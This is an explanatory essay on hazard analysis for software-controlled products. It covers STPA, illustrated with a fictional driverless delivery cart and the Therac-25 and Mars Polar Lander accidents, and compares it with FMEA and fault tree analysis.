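# Anticipating harm when control is lost in software-controlled products

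## How software-controlled products come to harm people

Software now controls many products that can hurt people, including cars, lifts, infusion pumps, aircraft and radiotherapy machines. Hazard analysis is the work of finding out how such a product could injure or kill someone, early enough for its designers to change it. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson writes that most of the tools for this work are 50 to 70 years old and assume that accidents begin when a component fails, and count human error as one kind of failure. That assumption was fair for boilers and relays, but a software-controlled product can injure people while every component works, so newer methods start by examining how the product is controlled.

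### The control loop

A controller is a person, program or organisation that gives commands to something else, called the controlled process, and receives information back, called feedback. A driver is a controller, and so is a car's cruise control. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes every controller as also having a process model and a control algorithm. The process model is whatever the controller takes to be true of the process at that moment, held as a person's beliefs or the values of a program's variables. The control algorithm is the rule or habit of judgement that turns the process model into a command. Feedback then updates the model, and the loop repeats. Because the controller acts on its process model rather than on the actual state of the process, a faultless rule can still produce a dangerous command when the model is wrong.

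An invented driverless delivery cart serves as an example. It weighs 50 kg, travels on pavements at 6 km/h (a brisk walk, about 1.7 metres per second) and carries parcels under a lockable lid. Two obstacle sensors cover the path ahead. On-board software drives the cart, a remote operator can step in over the mobile network, and a fleet server assigns routes and sends updates.

| Controller | Commands it can give | Information it receives |
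|---|---|---|
| On-board software | Set speed, steer, brake, lock or unlock the lid | Obstacle-sensor readings, wheel speed, position, state of the lid lock |
| Remote operator | Stop, resume, steer by hand, unlock the lid | Sensor images and status messages, after a network delay |
| Fleet server | Assign a route, change a setting such as top speed, install an update | Position, fault logs, software version |

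The on-board software commands the motors and brakes, but it also takes commands from the operator and the server, so it is both a controller and a controlled process. A control structure is a diagram of all the controllers, with their commands and feedback. It can extend well beyond the machine to include the engineers who approve updates, whose feedback consists of whatever incident reports they receive.

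### Losses, hazards and loss of control

A loss is any outcome that the people concerned find unacceptable. The main examples are injury and death, but Leveson and Thomas also include damaged property, leaked data and a failed mission. Product standards more often use the narrower term "harm". The entry for *harm* (2013) in Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers injury, damage to health, and damage to property or the environment.

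"Hazard" has two meanings, which confuses people who work with both sets of documents. Electropedia's *hazard* (2013) is a "potential source of harm", a definition taken from the international guide for committees that write safety standards. By this definition, the cart's battery and moving mass are hazards for as long as the cart exists. In STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), the four-step method that the *Handbook* teaches, a hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss when surrounding conditions are at their worst. For the cart, one such state is driving too fast to stop within the distance its sensors cover. Designers can limit the cart's speed, but they can't control whether a child steps out in front of it. The standards' definition helps engineers list the dangerous things in a product, but the STPA definition is more useful for software because it gives them a condition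 they can forbid and then test for.

Loss of control of a product means that neither the software nor any person can keep the product's behaviour within safe limits in time to prevent harm. In writing about advanced AI, the same phrase refers to systems that escape human direction altogether. A product can be out of control briefly while people still have authority over it, as when a muddy sensor leaves a cart out of control for two seconds.

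### Why software rarely fails as a part does

Engineers can count how many bearings wear out or resistors burn out in a million hours, but software does not fail in these ways. According to Leveson, software leads to losses when it does exactly what its developers intended and that behaviour is unsafe in the surrounding system. She traces most of these losses to the requirements, either because the developers misunderstood how the system works or because nobody planned for some condition it could meet. Her support for "most" is a 1992 study and her own 2012 book, which is weak evidence for so general a claim, and she also has her own method to recommend. Even so, examples of the pattern are easy to find.

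The standard example is the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to cut the descent engines at touchdown, on a signal from very sensitive sensors in the legs. The sensors also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded during the descent. This was expected but left out of the software requirements, perhaps because the touchdown routine was not supposed to be running yet. The software engineers had decided to start it early to even out the load on the processor, and the false signal shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) finds that each part worked as specified: the vibration was within limits, the sensors passed on a momentary signal as required, and the computer shut down the engines as it was meant to. Checking each part against its own specification would therefore not have revealed the problem.

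### The Therac-25

The best-documented case of software injuring people is unusual because it involved coding errors. Leveson and Turner reconstructed it in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), using lawsuits, letters and the files of American and Canadian regulators. The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), and hospitals installed eleven of them. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, and three of them died from the overdose or its complications.

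The Therac-25 was dangerous because it combined two treatments in one machine. It treated shallow tumours with electrons spread out by magnets, and deeper ones with X-rays. To make the X-rays, it fired an electron beam about 100 times stronger at a target, then passed the X-rays through a filter that absorbed much of them. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, it hit the patient at almost full strength.

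The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks (devices that physically block an action until some condition is met) to guard against this. AECL chose not to duplicate all of them on the new machine and relied largely on the computer to check the turntable. One programmer had written the code over several years, documenting very little and reusing routines from older machines.

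AECL analysed the safety of this design in March 1983 using a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. The analysts assumed that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and they left out any that remained. They also assumed that programs do not wear out, which is true, but a design error is present from the first day. They attributed computer errors to faulty hardware or to random disturbances such as alpha particles. In effect, they analysed the computer as hardware, although the machine's safety depended almost entirely on the program. They assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to "Computer selects wrong mode". Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number.

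In March 1986 an experienced operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen within eight seconds. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the program detected edits only during the first part of that time. One software task moved the turntable to the position for electrons, while another kept the beam settings for X-rays. The software did not compare the two, and the screen showed "beam ready" despite the mismatch.

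The operator of a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine turned the beam on. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which no manual in the hospital explained, and displayed a dose of 6 units out of the 202 she had requested. The reading was low because the radiation had swamped the dose sensors. Harmless stops were routine on the machine, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient was already getting up from the table to find help when the second shot hit him. She could neither see nor hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. Later simulations indicated that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads, against a prescription of 180 for the day, in less than a second and on a spot about a centimetre across. He died five months later.

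AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, could not reproduce the fault and suggested an electrical problem. Three weeks later the same operator made the same quick correction, and a second patient received a fatal dose. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with her and found that the malfunction depended on how fast she typed. Leveson and Turner report that with practice he could produce it at will. A worn part would not fail so predictably. The flaw had been in the program throughout the two years before the first accident, during which the hospital treated more than 500 patients.

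The overdose at Yakima, Washington, in January 1987 had a different cause. Before each treatment the program ran a setup routine hundreds of times, adding one to a counter on each pass. The program checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. According to teaching notes from MIT, this counter was the machine's entire "software interlock". It was stored in a single byte, which can't hold a number above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press "set" on one of those passes, and the patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

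The Therac-20 provides a nearly controlled comparison for the effect of the missing interlocks, because its software contained the same editing error as the machine at Tyler. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that fuses blew whenever a new class of students began to practise on the machine, and he traced the trouble to the unusual ways they edited the screen. The protective circuits kept the beam off, so the error that killed two people in Texas caused only blown fuses in Chicago.

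After the second Yakima accident, AECL added a hardware circuit that cuts the beam after one excessive pulse, and an independent check on the turntable. *A History of the Introduction and Shut Down of Therac-25* (2003) records no further accidents on the refitted machines. This is weaker evidence than the Chicago fuses, because AECL corrected the known software errors at the same time. Leveson and Turner argue from the whole series of accidents that there will always be another bug, so no single software error should be able to cause a catastrophe. Thirty years later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

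Overconfident safety estimates also contributed to harm. After an overdose at Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL blamed a small position switch, although it never reproduced the fault. It redesigned the switch arrangement and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. When a patient at Yakima developed striped burns that December, the staff investigated her heating pad as a possible cause. Their physicist later wrote that, given the claimed improvement, they had not believed the machine could be at fault. Leveson and Turner think a software error is the more likely cause of the Hamilton overdose, but nobody can now establish what caused that accident or two of the others.

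### Four ways to lose control

The controller's model of the world may be wrong. The Mars lander's program recorded that the craft had landed while it was still in the air, and the operator in Tyler believed from her display that her patient had received almost no radiation. False, late or missing feedback can cause such errors, as can accurate feedback that the controller misinterprets. If mud on the cart's sensor produces a "path clear" reading when someone is in the way, the software will follow its rule correctly and drive the cart into them.

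Software can also cause harm when its belief about the situation is correct but its rule for acting on that belief is wrong. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device. The device disabled any car that moved with its engine off, as parked cars do on a ferry, and the ferries were stuck until enough tow trucks arrived. A naval example was more dangerous. During a planned test, a pilot tried to fire a dummy missile at the aircraft in front. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software, as designed, substituted a better-placed missile, which was live. The cart would have this kind of fault if its rule were to stop at once when anything seemed wrong, because it could then stop halfway across a road.

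A correct command may also not be carried out. When a lithium-ion battery malfunctioned on an aircraft in 2013, valves that should have opened to carry the smoke away did not open because the malfunction had shut down the unit that powered them. On the cart, the brake may slip on wet leaves, or a gap in network coverage may keep the operator's stop command from arriving.

Finally, there may be nobody able to intervene in time. The *Handbook* counts a command given too early, too late or out of order as a type of unsafe command, and lists delayed feedback among the reasons a controller's process model goes wrong. Thomas lists four conditions for control, taken from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby: a controller needs a goal, a way to act on the system, a way to observe its state, and a model of it. A person can meet all four and still be too late. Working monitors in Tyler would not have spared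 the patient the first shot, which was over in less than a second, but they might well have spared him the second.

A proposed rescuer can prevent an injury only if the time to notice the problem, the time to decide and the time for the command to take effect add up to less than the time between the first sign of trouble and the injury. Suppose a pedestrian steps out four metres ahead of the cart and the sensors miss her. At 6 km/h, the cart reaches her in 2.4 seconds. If the image takes one second to reach the remote operator, the operator takes 1.5 seconds to react and the stop command takes half a second to return, the brakes begin to work only after three seconds, too late for the operator to protect her.

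## Finding unsafe commands with STPA

The cart can hit the pedestrian who steps out four metres ahead even when the operator, the network and the brakes all work as designed. STPA is a way to find such problems on paper, ideally before anyone builds the product. A team names the losses and hazards, draws the control structure, lists the commands that could create a hazard, and works out why each might occur.

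### The accident model behind the method

Many older methods treat an accident as a chain of events. In Leveson and Thomas's example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts under pressure, and the fragments hit somebody. Engineers who think this way try to break the chain by coating the metal, thickening the wall or putting a screen around the tank.

STPA is based on a different model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, safety depends on constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft or a maximum pressure in a well, and accidents happen when nothing enforces a constraint well enough. The burst tank fits this model because nobody kept the pressure below what the weakened metal could bear. The model also covers accidents in which every part works. Software, mechanical interlocks, maintenance procedures, insurers and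 laws can all enforce constraints.

The rudder pedals in a flight simulator at the University of Graz keep breaking, although the same pedals hold up in the certified aircraft. An aircraft's nose dips slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator's software leaves this out. Without that feedback, pilots brake harder and longer than they need to. The best repair is therefore to the software, whereas someone looking for a weak link would fit stronger pedals or retrain the pilots.

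STAMP is a set of assumptions about accidents. Its worth depends on whether it helps analysts find dangers they would otherwise miss. Experiments can test this by comparing STPA with other methods.

### Step one: losses, hazards and the boundary

The people with a stake in the cart first agree on the losses they refuse to accept:

- L-1: injury to or death of a person
- L-2: damage to the cart or to other property
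- L-3: theft or loss of a parcel

The team then writes down the states of the whole cart that could lead to these losses, with the losses in brackets:

- H-1: the cart moves towards a person or obstacle closer than its stopping distance [L-1, L-2]
- H-2: the cart is on a road anywhere other than an approved crossing [L-1, L-2]
- H-3: the cart is still on a crossing when traffic may move [L-1, L-2]
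- H-4: the lid is unlocked while the cart moves, or while nobody entitled to the parcel is there [L-1, L-3]

Analysts turn each hazard into a safety constraint that rules it out, for example that the cart must never be on a crossing when traffic may move. Leveson and Thomas suggest listing no more than about seven to ten hazards, because people can't easily see what is missing from a long list.

The team also has to decide what counts as the system. Leveson and Thomas put the boundary around whatever the designers can change. Engineers at a nuclear plant can't control the wind that might carry radioactive material to a city, but they can control the release. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), which concerns electric aircraft that take off vertically, follows the same rule. The cart's system includes the software, sensors, operator's desk and fleet server, but not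 pedestrians or weather. The company can't rebuild the mobile network, but it can decide what the cart does when the signal drops, so that response belongs inside the system.

A team short of time can narrow the analysis further. In *STPA Guide*, written for the Finnish research institute VTT, Berger (2024) suggests leaving out maintenance and restarts, or considering only certain weather. Berger also lists the operating conditions at this stage. For the cart, these would include darkness, wet leaves, crowds outside a school and a lost signal.

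Berger's own example shows that narrowing the analysis can hide a problem. A driverless machine that weighs about 30 tonnes when loaded drives around an industrial site at up to 30 km/h. Its safety sensors detect a person at 4 metres at most, but it needs about 15 metres to stop from top speed on dry asphalt. Its lidar and radar may have a longer range. Berger assumes that the machine can stop within the distance it observes, but leaves its safety functions out of the analysis, so none of the later steps would test that assumption.

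### Step two: the control structure

The diagram shows controllers with more authority higher up, with commands going down and feedback going up. The fleet server and remote operator are above the on-board software, which is above the motors, brakes, steering and lid lock.

Leveson and Thomas work out what feedback a controller needs by reasoning backwards from its responsibilities. An aircraft's brake computer has to pulse the brakes in a skid, so it must detect skids, and for that it needs the wheel speeds. Applying the same reasoning to the cart's eight commands gives this table.

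| Command | From and to | What the giver must know | Feedback available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive, brake, steer | On-board software to motors, brakes and steering | Where people, obstacles and kerbs are; the cart's speed | Obstacle sensors, position, wheel speed |
| Unlock lid | On-board software or remote operator to lock | Whether the cart has stopped; who is standing at the lid | Wheel speed or images; no check of the person's identity |
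| Remote takeover, remote stop | Remote operator to on-board software | What is around the cart now; who is in control | Sensor images and status messages, after a delay |
| Push update | Fleet server to on-board software | Whether the cart is parked and will stay parked | Position, but not speed |
| Set speed limit | Fleet server to on-board software | How crowded and slippery the pavement is | None |

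The table already shows some design flaws. The software can unlock the lid with no information about who is there, and the server sets speed limits with no information about the pavement.

How much detail to draw in the diagram is a matter of judgement. Leveson and Thomas start with a coarse diagram that shows one "flight crew" instead of two or three pilots and leaves out the radios and satellites that carry a command. They add sensors and actuators (the devices that carry out commands, such as brake motors) in step four. Berger finds it impractical to redraw the diagram that late and would include the ones that matter from step two. The cart has two obstacle sensors, so its team could do either. For a product with hundreds of sensors, waiting until step four spares the team from drawing many that turn out not to matter.

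Managers and regulators can be controllers too. Managers decide how many carts each operator watches, and if each watches twenty, a stop command may come late however good the software is. The company can change that number, so managers belong in the diagram if the team has the authority to question their decisions. The company doesn't control a city council that issues permits, but the team may still draw the council above the company, because the council can only act on the incident reports it receives. The worked example stops at the fleet server to limit the commands to eight.

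Beginners often find it hard to decide who controls whom. A pedestrian who steps in front of the cart makes it stop, but she isn't a controller because she has no authority over it and isn't pursuing a goal for it. According to Leveson and Thomas, mistakes about this usually do little harm to the analysis. If a team draws a command as feedback, it will still consider what happens when that feedback is late or missing.

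### Step three: 32 cells

A command can be unsafe because the controller does not give it, gives it in the wrong situation, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for the wrong length of time. Checking eight commands for these four types of error gives a table of 32 cells. A full entry names the controller, the type of error, the command, the context and the hazard, for example, "The on-board software does not give the brake command while a person is in the cart's path [H-1]." The table below shortens each entry to its context and hazard.

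| Command | Not given | Given | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or held too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | On a crossing, with the way ahead clear [H-3] | With a person closer than the stopping distance [H-1] | Before the recipient has shut the lid [H-4] | Held after the pavement ends at a kerb [H-2] |
| Brake | While a person is in the path [H-1] | On a crossing, with the way ahead clear [H-3] | More than 0.8 seconds after a person steps out two metres ahead [H-1] | Released before the person has left the path [H-1] |
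| Steer | Where the pavement bends [H-2] | Towards the road, beside a kerb [H-2] | After the cart has passed the start of a bend [H-2] | Held after the bend ends [H-2] |
| Unlock lid | While the lid has caught someone's sleeve [H-5] | With nobody entitled to the parcel present [H-4] | Before the cart has stopped [H-4] | Not applicable: the lock takes a single signal, and "lock" is a separate command |
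| Remote takeover | When the software can't find its way off a crossing [H-3] | Near pedestrians, when images arrive over a second late [H-1] | After the cart has left the pavement [H-2] | Ended before the software is ready to drive [H-1, H-3] |
| Remote stop | When the cart keeps moving towards a person [H-1] | While the cart is on a crossing [H-3] | After the person is closer than the stopping distance [H-1] | Not applicable: "resume" is a separate command |
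| Push update | While carts run a version with a known braking fault [H-1] | While the cart is moving [H-1] | New braking software before the sensor software it depends on [H-1] | Broken off with half the files installed [H-1] |
| Set speed limit | When the route passes a school at closing time [H-1] | At a speed too high for the sensors' range [H-1] | After the cart has entered a crowd [H-1] | Lifted before the cart has left the crowd [H-1] |

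The entry for late braking needs a number. Suppose the brakes slow the cart by 2 metres per second every second, so it stops from 6 km/h in 0.7 metres. If a person steps out two metres ahead, the cart can travel for another 1.3 metres, or 0.8 seconds, before it has to brake. On wet leaves that halve the braking force, it needs 1.4 metres to stop, leaving less than 0.4 seconds before it has to brake. The entry in the table is therefore correct only for dry pavement. A team that doesn't yet know such a number can write "TBD" (to be decided), as Leveson and Thomas do, and carry on.

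A "not applicable" entry is worth checking. Leveson and Thomas use one for a flight crew's command to power off the brake computer, because the danger of leaving the computer off too long will appear under "power on". This works only if the team also analyses the opposite command. The eight commands here do not include "lock lid" or "resume", so each of the two "not applicable" cells depends on a row that the team still has to add.

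Failing to unlock the lid can delay a delivery, but it can also leave a child's sleeve trapped, which none of the four hazards covers. Leveson and Thomas treat an unsafe action that matches no listed hazard as a sign that the first list may be incomplete. The team would then add H-5: the cart holds part of a person's body or clothing [L-1].

A cell can also hold several entries. The software might brake for a person but too weakly, so for any command with an amount or a direction, the team considers whether it could be too much, too little or in the wrong direction. The team keeps an entry even when a safeguard exists, because STPA is a worst-case method. The operator might stop the cart when the software fails to, but might also be looking at another cart.

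Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete". That claim applies only to the columns, so a team can fill every column and still overlook a context such as the caught sleeve. In *Discussion of Some FAQ Submitted by Workshop Attendees*, Leveson (2024) questions whether it is ever possible to tell that most engineering analyses are complete, because there are always unknowns and flawed assumptions.

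### Step four: why the cart might not brake

The team now explains how each unsafe action could happen. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) divides the search by where the control loop goes wrong. For the missing brake command, the software may have correct information about the person and still not brake, or it may lack that information. The software may also give the command without the brakes receiving it, or the brakes may receive it without the cart slowing down. The team includes these last two cases because the person is in the same danger even though the software gave the command.

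Seven loss scenarios for this one cell might read as follows:

1. The sensors correctly report a child who steps out 1.4 metres ahead. To avoid braking for blowing leaves, the software ignores any object until it has seen it for half a second. By then the cart has travelled 0.8 metres, and the 0.6 metres that remain are too short to stop in.
2. The lower sensor reports a toddler, but the upper one looks over her head and reports a clear path. The software brakes only when both sensors agree, because its designers wanted fewer false stops.
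3. The operator has taken over to steer round some roadworks. In remote mode the software leaves braking to the operator, who believes that it still brakes for obstacles.
4. Mud covers both sensors. Their specification includes no signal for "cannot see", so they send "path clear".
5. The sensor cable works loose. The software goes on using the last reading it received, which showed an empty pavement.
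6. The software gives the brake command, but the motor controller carries out commands in order of arrival and still has several drive commands waiting.
7. The brakes lock the wheels, and the cart slides on wet leaves.

Only the fifth scenario involves a broken part. In the second, each sensor meets its specification and the rule for combining their readings has a sensible purpose. The third would not happen on Berger's industrial machine, which keeps its safety functions on during remote driving.

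A scenario is complete when it identifies a cause that someone can act on. In an example from Leveson and Thomas, an aircraft's computer fails to brake after landing because it wrongly registers the aircraft as stopped. To be useful to a designer, the scenario must also explain that error, which can occur when the anti-skid system makes the measured wheel speed drop briefly to zero while the aircraft is still moving. The designer then knows not to trust that wheel speed signal. Thomas has analysts look each time for causes that involve a failure and causes that don't, and reports that experts on real projects supplied useful answers in under 15 minutes.

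The same search works when the controller is a person. *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026), a workshop exercise from MIT and Google, considers an engineer who does not withdraw a faulty software release while it is harming users. The engineer may see the errors but blame something else because no customer has complained. The monitoring may send its test requests along a path that still works. If the engineer does order the withdrawal, a freeze on all changes may block it, or the old release may need a version of the database that no longer exists.

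Remedies need the same scrutiny. For the Mars Polar Lander, Thomas lists one remedy in which the software filters out touchdown signals for a set number of milliseconds. The cart's first scenario comes from a similar filter, which the engineers added for an equally good reason.

### Errors in the worksheets

Most mistakes in an STPA worksheet are visible in the wording, so a reviewer who doesn't know the product well can find many of them. The entries below are typical first drafts for the cart.

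| Draft entry | What is wrong | Better entry |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard: "Brake failure" | It names a part and a cause, so the team will overlook other causes | "The cart moves towards a person closer than its stopping distance" |
| Hazard: "The cart drives unsafely" | It uses the word it is supposed to define | The same hazard, with the distance stated |
| Hazard: "The cart is moving on a pavement" | The cart has to do this to be useful | "The cart is on a road anywhere other than an approved crossing" |
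| Unsafe action: "The software does not brake" | It has no context, and not braking is usually right | "... while a person is in the path" |
| Unsafe action: "The software unlocks the lid, resulting in theft" | An outcome has taken the place of the context | "... with nobody entitled to the parcel present" |
| Unsafe action: "The software does not brake when it believes the path is clear" | The belief is a possible cause and belongs in step four | "... while a person is in the path" |
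| Loss scenario: "Sensor failure" | It is a bare cause, with no account of how it leads to harm | The fifth scenario above |

Feedback arrows are harder to check because a wrong one looks the same as a right one. Leveson describes a pressure vessel with two relief valves. An operator tells the software to open the first valve and will open the second by hand if the first fails. The first valve sticks shut, but the software reports it as open because it has recorded its own command as the valve's position. The operator therefore leaves the second valve shut, and the vessel explodes. A reviewer can catch this error by tracing each arrow back to the physical source of its signal. If the cart's "brake on" message comes from the software that ordered the braking rather than from the wheels or brake, the operator can't tell from it whether the cart is slowing down.

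Reviewers should also check the numbers that link scenarios to unsafe actions and hazards, because even the manuals contain errors in them. The loss scenarios in Berger's guide mostly just name a cause, such as a failure in the traffic control system, and are repeated almost word for word for several unsafe actions. Some are linked to unsafe action 1.4, which is missing from the guide's list. The *Handbook* links braking during take-off to hazard 4.6 in one place and hazard 4.5 in another. Such errors do little harm in a teaching example, but an engineer on a real project might use the links to decide whether a safeguard is still needed.

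### Labour, judgement and missing probabilities

The most common complaint is the amount of work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) warns that the number of items can grow exponentially. This growth comes from combining contexts, since each command adds only four cells. Five yes-or-no conditions, such as wet or dry and dark or light, make 32 combinations. A team that checked each of the cart's 32 cells against all of them would have 1,024 cases before it wrote any loss scenarios. *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* (2025) adds that teams lack ways to manage and rank the resulting requirements, particularly when development moves fast.

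Leveson (2024), in *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, replies that STPA takes orders of magnitude less work than the alternatives. One reason is that analysts start from hazards and so spend no time on faults that can't hurt anyone. They can also start with a coarse diagram and add detail only where it matters. The most concrete figure comes from Thomas and colleagues, who report that a Google team found seven critical flaws in 26 engineer-hours, in a design the company had already approved and was ready to ship. They estimate that finding the flaws later would have meant losing weeks or months. This is good evidence that a short analysis can save more time than it takes. But it is one project, chosen by people who promote the method, and it can't support a claim about orders of magnitude unless someone also counts the hours another method would have taken on the same design.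 Analysts also need training, which Thomas puts at about 40 hours of hands-on instruction.

Another objection is that the results depend on who does the analysis. Users told Thomas that the table of unsafe actions worked well but that writing scenarios felt "ad-hoc". He addresses that complaint with his four-part search. He reports that it has made results more consistent and less dependent on the analyst, and that every application has found critical scenarios that people had overlooked. He also admits that it has more rules and takes longer to teach, and that it is unclear whether it takes longer to carry out. The extra scenarios are a real gain, but almost any second search will find something that the first one missed. To show that the analyst matters less, two teams would have to analyse the same design separately and arrive at similar lists. Even then, the search can't supply knowledge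 that nobody on the team has, so an analyst who has never seen the cart on wet leaves may not write the seventh scenario.

STPA also produces no probabilities, which frustrates managers who have to decide which repairs to make and regulators who expect a number. Leveson replies by asking whether a bad number is worse than none. The unjustified figure of 10⁻¹¹ in the Therac-25 analysis suggests that it can be. Before the aircraft battery malfunctions of 2013, the manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. Leveson and Thomas note that two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

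Leveson argues in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019) that past failure rates are a poor guide to a new design, and that no such rates exist for mistakes in software requirements. The official assessment of an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter rated the loss of flight information on the displays as catastrophic but improbable, because of duplicate hardware and careful software development. Duplicate hardware protects against wear but not against a design error that both copies share. An STPA analysis of the same helicopter found realistic ways that every failure the assessment had dismissed as improbable could occur. Leveson also describes a naval vessel whose operators ignored the STPA results and put it into service. Within two months it collided with a nuclear submarine in a way that "sounds like" one of the scenarios. The cautious wording is right, because an analysis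 that lists hundreds of scenarios has a fair chance of including one that resembles a later accident.

Leveson proposes rating each scenario by how strongly the designers could control it, instead of by its likelihood. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), an MIT thesis she supervised, similarly uses the effectiveness of the available safeguards as a stand-in for probability. This gives a team with 200 scenarios and money for 20 repairs some basis for choosing. But two dangers can be equally hard to control even if one threatens the cart every day and the other once in ten years, and most teams would want to fix the daily one first. For parts that wear out, such as the cart's brake pads and sensor cable, engineers can count failures, and they have no reason to discard those figures.

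## Tracing faults and deviations, and choosing a method

Long before STPA existed, engineers built methods of hazard analysis around faults such as worn brake pads and loose cables. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team goes through the product one part at a time and works out what happens if that part fails. In fault tree analysis, the team starts with one accident and works back to the faults that could cause it. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the team looks for ways each function could do something other than what it is meant to do. *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014), a report on control systems in nuclear plants, describes all three as standard practice in many industries. The cart's builders need to know what these methods can teach them that they would miss with STPA, and whether there is good evidence that one method finds more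 than another.

### FMEA: from each part to its effects

An FMEA team divides the product into parts and writes down what each part is for. It then lists the ways each part can fail (the "failure modes"), with their causes and effects. Finally it rates the failures, usually by multiplying scores for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and decides what to do about the worst. Four rows of the cart's FMEA might look like this.

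| Part and purpose | Failure mode | Cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower obstacle sensor: detects low objects and small children | Sends no new readings | Cable works loose | The software uses the last reading, and the cart may hit a person |
| Brake pads: stop the cart within 0.7 metres | Grip too weakly | Wear | The cart hits someone its sensors had detected |
| Wheel-speed sensor: reports the cart's speed | Reads zero while the cart is moving | Damaged wiring | The software treats the cart as parked and may unlock the lid |
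| Lid lock: holds the lid shut | Stays open | Grit in the bolt | Someone steals the parcel, or the lid swings into a passer-by |

Large products need several such tables, which link together. As Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) explain in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, an effect at one level becomes a failure mode at the next level up. If a pin corrodes inside the sensor's plug, the effect is that the sensor sends no readings. For the engineer responsible for braking, this is a failure mode, and its effect is that the cart doesn't brake. A supplier can therefore analyse the sensor alone and pass the list of effects to the cart's builders.

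FMEA's great advantage is that a reviewer can check the table against the parts list for anything missing. STPA has no such check for its loss scenarios. But an FMEA table needs a lot of rows. A cart with 300 parts and three failure modes for each would need 900, many of them about parts that can't hurt anyone.

FMEA also misses combinations of failures, because the team considers one failure at a time. If the software brakes whenever either obstacle sensor detects a person, losing one sensor does little harm. The table will then list a mild effect for each sensor's failure but have no row for the loss of both. FMEA would also miss the toddler in the STPA example, because neither sensor has failed in that case. Only the lower sensor detects the toddler, and the software waits for both to agree.

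Software is hard to analyse for a related reason. Teikari points out that its failure modes are generally unknown, so analysts usually have to consider failures of whole functions, such as "obstacle detection reports nothing" or "obstacle detection reports a person who isn't there". This can still be useful, but it depends on someone thinking of how the function could misbehave, much as STPA does.

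### Fault trees: from one accident to its causes

Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed fault trees in the early 1960s to analyse the Minuteman missile. To build a fault tree, a team chooses one unwanted event, the "top event", and writes its immediate causes underneath. It joins them with an OR gate if any one is enough to cause the event, or an AND gate if all must happen together. It repeats this for each cause, stopping at events simple enough to need no further explanation.

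For the cart, the top event could be "the cart does not brake for a person in its path". Four causes sit below an OR gate:

- neither sensor reports the person (an AND gate, because the lower and upper sensors must both fail)
- the software discards a correct report
- the brake command doesn't reach the brakes
- the brakes don't slow the cart

The team can list the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest groups of events that are enough to cause the top event. This tree has four. One consists of both sensors failing, and the other three each contain a single event. From this list, the designers can see that adding a third sensor would not help if the cart's only set of brakes failed.

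The AND gate above is correct only if the software brakes when either sensor reports a person. If it brakes only when both do, as in the toddler's case, one failed sensor is enough to prevent braking, and the gate should be an OR. The sensors and wiring are identical in both designs, so a team drawing the tree from the wiring diagram alone could easily choose the wrong gate.

If the team knows how often each basic event happens, it can calculate how often to expect the top event. It multiplies probabilities at an AND gate if the events are independent, and it can add them at an OR gate if the probabilities are small. The arithmetic also needs checking. Teikari gives an example with two pumps, either of which can supply enough water. Each pump can fail in four ways, each with a probability of 0.01, and Teikari calculates the probability of losing both pumps as 0.148. But each pump has a probability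 of about 0.04 of failing, so the probability of losing both is about 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.0016, and the published answer is almost a hundred times too high.

Teikari advises leaving the calculation out of fault trees for software, because a program is either correct or incorrect, and anyone who knew it was incorrect would fix it. This is a slight oversimplification, because a programming error does harm only under certain conditions, and those conditions occur with some frequency. In the Therac-25 accident at Yakima, the program skipped its safety check on one pass in 256. But nobody could have put that figure into a fault tree without already knowing about the error. A fault tree without numbers can still help engineers find mistakes in a program's logic.

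### Why two sensors may be little safer than one

Suppose each of the cart's obstacle sensors has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any given hour, and a failed sensor reports a clear path. If the failures are independent, so that one makes the other no more likely, the chance of both in the same hour is

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 100 million.

A company with 1,000 carts, each working ten hours a day, would expect this about once in 27 years.

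Now suppose that 5% of sensor failures have a cause that disables both sensors at once. Mud could do it, or a shared power supply, or a technician who makes the same mistake when adjusting each sensor. Engineers call these common-cause failures. The chance of losing both sensors in an hour becomes

5% × 1/10,000 = 5 in a million.

Independent failures add only about 1 in 100 million to this. The rate is about 500 times higher than before, so the same company would expect both sensors to fail on one of its carts about every 20 days.

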